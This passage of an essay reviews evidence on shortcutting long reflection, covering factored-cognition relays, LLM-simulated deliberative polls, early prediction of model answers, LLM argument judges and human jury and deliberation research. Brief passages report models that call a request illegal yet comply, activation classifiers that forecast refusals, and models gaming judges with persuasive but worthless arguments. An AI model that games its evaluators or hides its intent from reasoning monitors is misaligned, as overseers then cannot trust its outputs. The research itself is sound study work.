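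A fair test should also give undivided reasoning as much effort as divided reasoning. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies of AI agents that exchange messages. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one model, but 53 of those gains disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the results. When the single model could do this or had the same budget as the team, teams were about four percentage points behind on average. Many of these teams debated a question that every member could see instead of dividing it, so this is only indirect evidence about factored cognition.

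*PACE* also contains a theorem that applies to HCH, the imagined person who consults copies of herself. If everyone starts with the same information, their messages can't add any, though they can pass on the results of more thinking. Copies of one person all start with what that person knows, so any advantage a tree of them has must come from better use of thinking time.

### A relay that works

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to think in chunks of about 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, which the paper compares to about 20 textbook pages. At the end of each chunk, the model keeps little besides the question and its last 4,000 tokens. On competition mathematics, it did at least as well as a model trained to think for 24,000 tokens without interruption. It also kept improving when allowed to think for longer, and some problems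 took it as many as 140,000 tokens to solve.

This relay had two advantages over Ought's. Every chunk starts with the original question and a generous extract from the previous chunk, and training rewards the model for leaving notes that lead to a correct answer. Larger models that Aghajohari and colleagues tested without this training did about as well reasoning in chunks as reasoning continuously on small crosswords, but worse on 14-by-14 ones. In a large crossword, the solver has to remember many words it has already found, and these may not fit into the extract.

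Methods that split reasoning into a tree of subproblems usually pass on less of the working. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model opens a separate context for each subproblem and returns only the answer to the calling context. This saves space, but if the working contains a misread quotation, the model has no chance to notice it after returning to the calling context.

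### Wentworth's objection and the replies

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thought Ought's relay was bound to fail. In an essay that he called an uncharitable rant, he argued that companies run this experiment every day. Most of their employees are honest and trying to help, yet they divide intellectual work badly, because it is hard to coordinate people and explain to one person what another needs. For example, a business owner who also knew the law would usually draft a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, and that gap remains even though people have had centuries, and plenty of financial incentive, to close it.

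Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well. But he argues that a plan for aligning AI by factored cognition needs almost every problem to be divisible, at every level of the tree, and that one indivisible sub-problem may ruin the result. Like Christiano, he also worries that a huge tree will favour persuasive answers over true ones. A worker may ignore the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and the more compelling the message is, the further up people will pass it.

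The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also predicted that the relay would struggle, but he drew a milder conclusion. He thought ten minutes was too short to explain a hard problem even to a copy of oneself, and he would have been more hopeful about 30. He also expected copies of an AI to avoid much of the politics of a real office. Someone could design one elaborate way of working for all of them, whereas a company has to teach its methods to each employee. A tree of copies could also be vastly larger than any company. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, added that when economists explain why organisations waste effort, they generally assume that the members want different things.

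Wentworth granted the point about designing the method once, but replied that start-ups of about 20 people with broadly shared aims still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, so he saw no reason to expect an enormous one to be better.

The replies are right that Ought's experiments test little. Most of the relay players worked on only a few puzzles, and the claim trees had about four steps each. The experiments are too small to refute factored cognition, but they are also too small to support it, because results from 41 people or four steps are very weak evidence about a tree with 100,000 workers. The relay by Aghajohari and colleagues is good evidence that a reasoner can learn to hand work over well. The case for using more workers is weaker. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent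 could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks, and their results on planning support Wentworth's claim that some problems don't divide well.

### Questions with no answer key

All these experiments used problems whose answers could be checked independently. Project Euler checked the relay's answers, and a known algorithm gives every move in the Towers of Hanoi. The model that learned to leave itself good notes did so because it was rewarded for correct answers. There is no such check for the question about the chimpanzees' cages, so a tree's workers would have to practise on other questions, and the skill might not carry over.

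The film reviews offer a partial substitute, because the "truth" there was the opinion of someone who had read the whole text. Researchers could ask a few people to spend months with the complete records of a laboratory that keeps chimpanzees, then compare their moral verdicts with those of a tree whose workers each see one page. This would show what is lost by splitting the material, but not whether the verdicts reached after months of study are close to where a long reflection would end.

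Moral evidence can mislead in the same way as the quotation about rich kids. Suppose a worker reads only that a chimpanzee strikes the bars whenever a keeper approaches. This suggests that she is distressed, but the full records might show that she does this to start a game with the keepers she likes. Or the worker might see only a cheerful photograph of a chimpanzee who has been distressed for years. In either case, the worker's accurate report would mislead the person who relied on it.

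The weakest-link rule suits arguments in which every step is necessary. If a conclusion needs four independent steps and each is 90% likely to be sound, the conclusion is 66% likely to follow. If the four are instead independent reasons and any one is enough, the figure is 99.99%. Moral cases often combine both structures, and people may disagree about which parts are essential. Applied to these cases, the rule would discard many conclusions that several moderate reasons support together, just as small trees did poorly on reviews whose point was spread over two paragraphs.

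Some considerations matter only in combination. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example that amounts to tossing three coins and asking whether the number of heads is odd. You learn nothing about the answer from seeing one or two of the coins, but you know it once you see all three. Similarly, the urgency of a disease and the lack of another method may help to justify an experiment on chimpanzees only when both are present. A worker who considers either fact alone could correctly report that it doesn't justify the experiment, and someone who reads only those two reports could miss the case for it.

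Mistakes would also be harder to notice than the bug in the 41-person relay. The relay's players could at least tell that they hadn't finished, because the website never accepted an answer. A tree that left future patients out of its reasoning would still produce a conclusion on time, with no sign that it was wrong.

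## Can language models simulate a deliberation and forecast where it ends?

A researcher who doesn't want to divide up the question about the chimpanzees could give all of it to a language model in one of three ways. She could ask the model to forecast the result of a panel's discussion, such as the share of members who would oppose the cages after a weekend. She could have the model play every member, write out the discussion, and count the votes. Or she could let the model reason about the cages itself, stop it partway, and guess the answer it was going to reach. One method might work well and the others badly, so each needs its own evidence.

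### Simulated panels against real ones

Deliberative polls provide a standard for the role-play. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. In 2017 South Korea held one on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had six language models repeat it. For each model they created 498 agents, meaning copies of the model told to answer as a particular person, using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. The agents answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds. Among those who chose a side, these shares wanted construction to resume:

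| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29–89% | 69.5% | 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% | 45.0% | 43.0% |

A forecaster who assumed that three days of discussion would change nothing would have missed the final figure by 0.1 percentage points. The simulated debates missed it by 10 to 29 points, and with all six models they ended with a majority for halting construction. But opinion happened to stay still in this one poll, so the result doesn't show that truncation is usually better. Participants may also have switched in opposite directions without changing the total, which can't be checked because the organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys. The simulation also lacked the real session's expert presentations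 and moderators.

When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly, without assigning them roles, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The models could recall the result but could not reproduce it by role-play. Such recall also makes forecasting hard to test, because a model that correctly answers a question about a famous poll may be remembering the result. A proper test would use polls that took place after the model's training ended.

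Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, made a similar comparison with America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. Five of its questions concerned the supporters of the opposing party, for example whether they think clearly. Real participants became slightly less hostile. The models' agents, who read the same briefing but held no discussion, changed as follows on a scale from 0 to 10:

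| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 got the direction wrong, three models moved five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek V3 hardly moved. Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The agents played by GPT-5.1 and Gemini still became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in the people who had deliberated. Some of the simulated opinion change therefore seems to come from having more text in the prompt, whatever its topic.

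Gemini's errors varied too much with the wording of the questions for a single factor to correct them. If a model always moved 6.5 times too far, a forecaster could measure the exaggeration with a small real poll and divide by 6.5, which is roughly what Wali and Tayyab suggest for models that overshoot. But when they reworded the questions to name a party, Gemini's agents changed by a nearly human amount if it was the other party (−0.34) and moved in the opposite direction if it was their own (+0.42). Showing agents one another's answers reduced GPT-5.1's wrong-direction changes from four of the five questions to one, but raised Gemini's exaggeration from 6.5 times to 18.

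Simulated panels also contain too little disagreement. Jang and colleagues gave agents a Korean survey in which people choose their top two options from a list. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair about 46% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. Adding agents does little to help. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth only this many independent ones:

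n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, a panel of 640 agents is equivalent to about ten independent people, and enlarging it to a million agents doesn't change that.

A short chat between a real person and a model may predict where a deliberation ends better than a panel of agents does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six models, for about ten minutes on average, about proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. The proposals that gained support in the chats tended to be the ones that had gained it in the polls. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, and the chats left it about the same (+0.03). The chats therefore gave some indication of which way average opinion would move after much longer deliberation,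 but not of how much the partisan gap would narrow. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that the chats and the polls may change people's minds in quite different ways.

### Agents that change their minds without a discussion

Simulated debates can look convincing. When Jang and colleagues had groups of six agents debate Korean policy questions, 35 to 50% of the agents changed sides. They answered one another's points, gave reasons for both sides, and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they mentioned.

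Jang and colleagues tested whether the discussion caused the changes by running the same agents as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same average division of opinion as they had with discussion. Transcripts in which nobody changed sides also scored at least as well as the others on most measures of discussion quality. So a reader can't tell from a thoughtful transcript whether the arguments had any effect.

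The starting point made little difference either. On six of seven questions, groups finished close together whether they began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other, or evenly split. This probably reflects a preference built into the model, although among real people it would be excellent evidence of a definite endpoint, because it would mean that path dependence was weak. The simulated groups finished on the side that most agents had chosen when first asked, and on five of the seven questions the real population's view lay outside the range of the groups' endpoints. Jang and colleagues cite a similar result by Taubenfeld and others from 2024, in which agents playing committed partisans drifted towards the underlying model's own position whatever role they had.

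Researchers should repeat the simulation with several unrelated models before treating agreement between simulated groups as a sign of where people would end up. If the endpoint changes with the model, it reflects the model. Agreement across models would be better evidence, but still not conclusive, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

### What happens as a simulation runs longer

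Simulating a thousand-year reflection would take far more than three rounds, and a long simulation could go wrong in several ways. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) raises the possibility that models that discuss a question will converge on their shared biases, and so do worse than a simple average of their separate answers.

In the reactor simulation, agents were less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when the argument came with no source. This suggests a different problem from herding, which would spread mistakes through a simulated deliberation. If agents gave little weight to one another's arguments, discussion between them would be pointless.

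Agents gave far more weight to their own words. When Jang and colleagues presented a counter-argument as something the agent itself had said in its previous turn, 81 to 93% changed sides. In the debates on other questions, repeating an agent's starting position in a single line made the agent much less likely to move away from it. A language model continues whatever text is in front of it, so an early statement can shape everything that follows. After a few hundred turns, most of that text would be the simulation's own output. An agent that happened to condemn the cages in its first turn might keep condemning them only because it had already done so.

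The text can also become repetitive. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a test of moral judgment about images, describes a model that went back and forth between a right and a wrong verdict and finished on the wrong one, although a version without the extra reasoning had answered correctly. Even in the three-round debates, agents replied to one another more as time went on but justified their positions less well, and their average justification score fell from 2.10 to 1.82 out of 3. A repetitive simulation might run for the equivalent of centuries without producing any new considerations, and its unchanging answer would look like the end of a successful reflection.

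Most of the debates that started evenly split also ended with a clear majority. In a real deliberation, a minority that holds out may eventually find the decisive argument, but if the minority in a simulation switches sides early, no one is left to look for that argument.

### Stopping a model's reasoning early

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If researchers could predict the answer from the first part of the chain, they would at least have a working example of a shortcut to the result of a longer deliberation.

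In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried to predict whether a model's final answer would refuse or comply with a harmful request, such as how to smuggle drugs. The written reasoning was a poor predictor, since a model might call a task illegal and then give full instructions for it. The model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes, predicted the outcome better. The researchers recorded these at the end of each sentence, compressed them to 50 values, and trained a simple classifier on them. For one small model on one set of requests, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.69 when given all the reasoning, compared with about 0.52 for the best methods that used only the text and 0.27 for guessing.

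The classifier also worked before the reasoning had finished. Its F1 rose steadily from about 0.50 with none of the reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.80 with all of it, and Chan and colleagues judged that it needed about half to be reliable. They also compared a classifier trained to forecast the response many sentences ahead with one trained only to recognise what the model would answer if its reasoning were cut off at that point. In this setting, the second predicted the eventual response better, which suggests that models often settle early on whether to comply. Chan and colleagues tested only refusals, in models whose developers had given them no further safety training after teaching them to reason about mathematics.

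Models also often settle on an answer early when the question is about mathematics, logic or science. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after every sentence and made the model answer at once. Its confidence usually jumped in a single sentence and then stayed high. On average, the jump came 13 to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4 and 43 to 68% of the way through for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning before the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it.

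The text after the jump still contained doubts and rechecking, so a model's expressions of doubt are weak evidence that it hasn't settled on an answer. But Scalena and colleagues studied only cases in which reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence, and they could identify the jump with certainty only after the reasoning had ended. Other researchers have found much less early commitment. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), small models working on school mathematics had the right answer after one step in fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes work in which precise answers became readable only a step or two before the end, and cautions that a readable answer may not yet be a decision.

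### Does more reasoning change a model's moral verdict?

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning changed 1 to 9% of each model's yes-or-no verdicts and, more often, the ethical theory the model cited (9 to 19% of scenarios). If the reasoned verdict counts as the later one, acting on the instant verdicts would gain an average of 0.46 to 0.94, depending on the model, under the earlier payoffs of +1 for an unchanged verdict and −5 for a changed one.

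That looks like a success for truncation, but the reasoning was sometimes very short. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 tokens, which is a sentence or two, while Qwen 3.5 used 2,639. Some of the changes may be noise, because verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios varied when Madur asked the same question three times in the same mode. Madur also notes that many of the scenarios are famous, so the models may have memorised the usual answers. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed at first, reasoning raised the average number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. In four scenarios where all five models had agreed, one dissented after reasoning.

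*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) includes a small test with a longer chain of reasoning. It made the model OLMo-3 decide after 512 tokens of reasoning, then let it continue to 2,048. The model reached the same decision in 12 of 16 scenarios and changed it in the other four, with reversals in both directions. At that 25% reversal rate, acting on the early decisions would lose 0.50 on average. Sixteen scenarios are too few to rely on, but the result suggests that moral verdicts can look stable when a model goes from no reasoning to a little, and less stable when it reasons for longer.

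The endpoint may also depend on the model. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that more capable models reason more in terms of duties when a dilemma involves two groups of equal size, and more in terms of consequences when the groups differ in size. A forecast of where a model's reasoning ends would then need updating with each new model, even though the human reflection that the reasoning stands in for hasn't changed.

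### Models as judges of arguments

A model could judge the arguments instead of simulating people. If it can tell a good objection from a bad one, it could help participants in a short deliberation focus on the considerations that would matter in a long one.

In August 2026, researchers described such a judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. Their data consisted of critiques of arguments in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, each with a rating from a human expert. They first compared instant ratings with ratings given after written reasoning, using a measure of how often a model ranks critiques in a different order from the expert:

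| Model | Instant error | Error after reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 | 23% |

Reasoning helped the stronger model more. Part of Qwen's small gain may come from averaging, since the researchers used three reasoned ratings but only one instant rating.

Training Qwen on the experts' ratings helped much more than letting it reason. Training closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, and in one longer run it reduced the error on new critiques from 0.1106 to 0.0532. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. Before training, Qwen scored 29% of the worthless critiques written by models, and 10% of those written by people, at least 0.9 out of 1. Afterwards it gave none of them a score that high. Models had helped select the critiques written by other models, so these may have been unusually likely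 to mislead a judge. The improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so Qwen had not simply memorised their wording.

A judge that overrates fluent but worthless arguments would be dangerous in a simulated deliberation, where models write all the arguments. Training seems to correct much of this bias for ordinary critiques. The correction may fail when another model is searching for arguments that score well, and the researchers expect this gaming to be a major problem.

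Judging research plans is harder still. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did no better than chance. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, but no other model tested at several levels of effort improved consistently.

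Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' mistakes. Reversing the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they had been written for, despite instructions not to.

The human scores used as the standard came from a short deliberation. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. They changed some of their scores after talking in pairs, and might well have changed more after a month. A model that matched their scores perfectly would be forecasting J(10 minutes). If a model disagreed with them because it had correctly predicted what they would think a month later, the test would count its answer as wrong.

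### Why today's common view may come back as the result of reflection

A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. This text contains millions of arguments about ethics, but no record of a society that has reflected for a thousand years. When someone asks what such a society would conclude about caging chimpanzees, the model has nothing to draw on except what present and past writers think, including what they think a wiser society would say. It estimates

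E[ what today's writers would expect J(T) to be ]

instead of E[ J(T) ]. The two are equal only if today's writers are good forecasters of long reflection, which is the very thing in doubt.

Later training may strengthen the tendency. Developers reward answers that human raters approve of, and raters usually have minutes to decide. A conclusion that would take them years to accept will probably get a low rating, even if it is right. Telling the model to reflect for longer doesn't remove the problem, because the same training shapes each step of the reflection. The model may produce a longer and better-written defence of the view it would have given immediately.

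The result could still sound bold. If many educated writers now expect future generations to condemn the cages, the model's output may present it as a discovery that long reflection leads people to condemn them. A model trained only on texts from 1800 might have produced similarly confident predictions about the future.

Models can go beyond the majority view because their training text also includes unpopular arguments and facts that few people have put together. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to show people such arguments, rather than to predict what people will decide. For the question about the chimpanzees, a model could list fifty considerations in a minute, including some about future patients that a weekend panel would miss. This would help with the bias towards conclusions that are quick to reach, provided that people then judge the considerations themselves.

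Researchers could also test for the tendency directly with new deliberative polls in which discussion moved people away from the view most common in print at the time. A model that only repeats the most common view would do well on most polls but fail on these. A model that predicted these results correctly would show some ability to forecast deliberation, though only over a few days.

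## Is early agreement in a group a good guide to its later view?

The side with the majority in a jury's first vote usually wins. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found this in *The American Jury* (1966), after interviewing jurors from 225 trials to work out how each jury had first divided. They compared deliberation to developing a photograph, which "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined".

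*A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2008) analysed 367 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, using questionnaires from about 3,500 jurors. When a large majority (at least 8 of 12, for example) voted to convict on the first vote, the jury convicted 89% of the time. The corresponding figure for acquittal was 87%. The National Center for State Courts' *Are Hung Juries a Problem?*, based on the same project, reports that over 12% of large majorities for conviction ended in acquittal. This doesn't quite fit with the 89% conviction rate, but on either figure the first vote was a good predictor of the verdict.

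If the verdict counts as the right answer, acting on a large first majority for conviction would gain an average of 0.34 with the earlier payoffs of +1 and −5. But if juries always adopted their first majority, the first vote would predict the verdict perfectly, even though the verdicts would be no more accurate than the first votes. The 89% figure therefore can't show whether deliberation brought juries closer to the truth.

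Two explanations for the majority's success are probably both partly right. One is that strong evidence persuades most jurors before the vote and the rest after it. Jurors were more likely to vote guilty at first when the evidence was stronger, and 62% of them changed their minds at least once, so most weren't simply sticking to their first impressions. The other is that jurors in the minority give in without being persuaded. Waters and Hans asked jurors what they would have decided alone, and in 38% of the juries at least one juror's answer differed from the verdict. But some jurors may have thought the question was about their view before the discussion, so they may not all have been hiding a disagreement.

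Kalven and Zeisel found that the judge agreed with the jury in 78% of trials. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found agreement in over 70% of more than 300 trials (*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, 2005). This is some evidence that juries respond to the case in front of them, but the judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar could mislead them both.

### Following the first speakers

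Suppose twelve panel members must decide whether a laboratory's chimpanzees are distressed. Each has read a different day's records, which have a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. They give their opinions in turn. If the first two both say "distressed", the third has two pieces of evidence for that answer, so she should agree even if her own records point the other way. The fourth member therefore learns nothing from her agreement and should also agree whatever his own records show, as should everyone after him. This is an information cascade, and it leaves all twelve members agreeing on the basis of only two days' records.

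Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the panel is right are

Twelve agree after a cascade: (7/3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1

Ten agree and two disagree in independent secret votes: (7/3)⁸ ≈ 878 to 1

The divided panel is far more trustworthy than the unanimous one, although anyone who saw only the totals would think the opposite. Nobody in the cascade was careless or afraid to disagree. A jury's first vote may have a little of the same problem, because jurors can talk before they vote.

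### Talking with people who already agree

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 Colorado citizens to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Discussion made the liberals more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, an effect called group polarization. Their *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) reports that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so the participants weren't just saying what the rest of their group wanted to hear.

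Ordinary reasoning can produce this result. Suppose five people mildly oppose the cages. They all know the same argument in favour, and each knows two arguments against that the others haven't heard. Once they have shared these at a meeting, everyone knows ten arguments against the cages and one for them, so everyone has good reason to oppose them more strongly. By the same process, five laboratory scientists could move just as far towards supporting the cages.

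The test for overweighting described earlier, which checks whether a view weakens with longer thought, also fails when a group polarizes. The group's first view gets stronger, so by this test the group would seem to have given it too little weight. Early agreement would predict the later view very well in both Boulder and Colorado Springs, but the two groups can't both be approaching the endpoint unless there is more than one.

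### What only one member knows

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment on a third problem, now called the hidden profile. In a hidden profile, a group's members together have enough information to find the best option, but each member's share of it points to a worse one.

For example, a panel of four might be deciding whether to keep a laboratory's cages. All four members know the same two good reasons to keep them, and each also knows a different reason to get rid of them. If the reasons are equally strong, the panel has four reasons to get rid of the cages and two to keep them. But each member knows only one of those four reasons, along with both reasons to keep the cages, so on a secret first ballot they would all vote to keep them.

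Discussion should fix this, but it tends to favour what everyone already knows. If each member mentions any given fact with probability 0.3, the chance that a fact comes up is

Known to all four: 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

Known to one: 30%

On average, the panel will hear 1.5 of the two reasons to keep the cages and 1.2 of the four reasons to close them, so the discussion will seem to confirm the vote. Repeating shared information makes this worse. In a 2003 experiment by Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek, groups were more likely to switch from a worse option to a better one when members didn't repeat it.

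Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups made better decisions when they brought up more of the information that only one member knew. An earlier meta-analysis of information sharing in teams found that structured discussion and cooperation helped members share what they knew, but that members shared less when they differed more from one another. Choosing a varied panel may therefore not be enough to get members to share what they know, since those with the most to tell each other may be the least likely to share it.

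### Deliberative polls

Sunstein (2000), who later worked on the Colorado experiment, accepted that groups of randomly chosen citizens in deliberative polls do not systematically polarize. He attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims about each issue.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. What they call a person's "full-consideration attitude" is essentially the endpoint of her reflection. If A is her present support for a policy and A* is her full-consideration support, both on a scale from 0 to 1, her present view has a quality of

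1 − |A − A*|

Since nobody knows A*, Luskin and colleagues looked for signs that social pressure was changing people's minds. Counting each group's discussion of each issue separately, they had 2,601 cases:

| Change during the discussion | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Members' views became more alike | 60% | 0.013 |
| The group moved towards the nearer extreme | 45% | −0.022 |
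| The group moved towards its socially advantaged members | 45–49% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

The negative figures mean the average change was in the opposite direction. All the average changes are tiny, although individual participants moved by about a fifth of the scale on average.

Luskin and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference from other groups. The organisers recruit a random sample of people and assign them to groups at random, so most groups contain real disagreement. They don't ask for a joint decision. They also discourage votes and shows of hands during discussion, and collect opinions in confidential questionnaires. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the arguments.

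That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show that participants moved closer to A*. All the groups in a poll read the same briefing. If the briefing left out an important consideration, every group could miss it without becoming more extreme, more alike or more deferential.

### Do advantaged members decide the result?

Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, studied both what participants said and how their opinions changed in a two-day online poll of 664 young Americans in 2021, who met in groups of about ten. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after allowing for race and education. White participants and those with more education also spoke longer.

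Advantaged members spoke more, but this did not clearly give them more influence. Kim defined advantage in eleven ways, by sex, race, education and combinations of these, and checked whether each group had moved towards the initial view of its advantaged members. This happened in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on the definition, where 50% would suggest no influence. The highest figure was for white men with the most education (118 of 204 cases). That is more than chance would usually produce in a single comparison, but it is less surprising as the highest of eleven. Most participants were college students who had not been selected at random, so the gaps in status may have been smaller than in the general population.

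Juries may be more vulnerable than deliberative polls. Kim cites a 2024 study by Karpowitz and others in which jurors of colour changed their opinions more often than white jurors, and this altered verdicts. Jurors must usually reach a joint decision, while participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree.

### A change that faded

The best-known recent deliberative poll is America in One Room, whose results served earlier as a standard for simulated panels. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe its design in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas, while a control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. In 90-minute sessions, participants met in groups of about 13 and questioned experts.

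Republicans and Democrats were strongly divided on 26 of the 47 policy proposals at the start, and after the weekend they had moved closer together on 20 of the 26. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, but learned that undocumented immigrants have low crime rates and pay significant taxes.

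In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again. Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back to their original policy views, and their remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. But just before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this gap to greater political engagement. According to PolicyEd, participants who had started with little interest in politics were more likely than similar people in the control group to vote and to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

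The answers people gave before the weekend predicted their opinions ten months later better than the answers they gave at the end of it. This doesn't show that the earlier answers are better estimates of what people would think after long reflection, because the participants had spent most of the ten months on other things, during a bitter election campaign. Fishkin and colleagues argue that organisers should consult people while the issues are fresh, and that later reversion doesn't matter for that purpose.

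They may be right, but a judgment that fades after participants go home could have been a temporary effect of the hotel, the experts and the friendly company. Organisers could test this by bringing the same people back for a second weekend with different experts and a new briefing. If participants quickly returned to the views they held at the end of the first weekend, the arguments had probably persuaded them. If they reached different views, the first result had depended on the setting.

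### Moral questions in small groups

Agreement on a moral question can depend on who is in the group. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two large experiments in which people first judged individually how acceptable various actions were, then tried to agree in groups of three. Groups that reached agreement often included people who held extreme views without much confidence and someone who was confident in a moderate view. These confident moderates, called "confident grays", had the most influence on the group's answer, apparently by acting as mediators.

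Suppose three people rate the acceptability of the cages at 1, 5 and 9 out of 10. If only the person who answered 5 is confident, they may settle on 5 within minutes. If only the person who answered 1 is confident, they may reach a different answer or none. An early agreement at 5 would show that a compromise was available, which is useful to know because Ord wanted the long reflection to end in the best available conciliation if people couldn't converge. But it wouldn't show that anyone had found a better argument.

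We can check whether discussion improves answers to factual questions. A TED talk about related research describes an audience that answered questions alone and then in groups of five. The average of the groups' agreed answers was much more accurate than the average of the individual answers. No comparable check exists for moral questions, so the benefits of discussion may not carry over to them.

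People are also poor at predicting whether a moral discussion will end in agreement. In Niella and Hodges's *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (2020), people who only imagined the conversation expected agreement less often than pairs who talked face to face reached it. Imagining a debate is therefore probably a poor substitute for holding one.

### Agreeing for connected reasons

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measure something other than agreement. Members of a forum rank 20 to 40 statements about an issue, such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas", and then rank a few policies. For each pair of members, the researchers calculate how closely the two rankings of statements match (r₁) and how closely the two rankings of policies match (r₂). The pair's inconsistency is

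|r₁ − r₂| / √2

Two people's level of agreement on policy should roughly match their level of agreement on the issue itself. The group's score, called the Deliberative Reason Index, rises as pairs become more consistent in this way, so a group can score well even when its members disagree strongly.

In one case, twelve citizens considered a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. At first they agreed fairly well about the considerations but not about what to do, which Niemeyer and colleagues blame on misleading political campaigns by both sides. Deliberation raised the group's score from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues studied 19 forums, all in Western countries, and the score rose in 16 of them. It rose most where members first spent time building the group, for example by writing their own rules for discussion. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones, which is discouraging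 if extra time is supposed to be the main benefit of a long reflection.

The index could help distinguish considered agreement from agreement that people reached by giving in. If panel members all condemn the cages but still disagree about what matters, some of them may have gone along with the rest. However, people can reach the same verdict for different and equally good reasons. One member might object to the suffering and another to the loss of freedom. The index would count their agreement as inconsistent, though that agreement might survive new evidence better than one that rests on a single shared reason. A group that shares a false belief can also score well.

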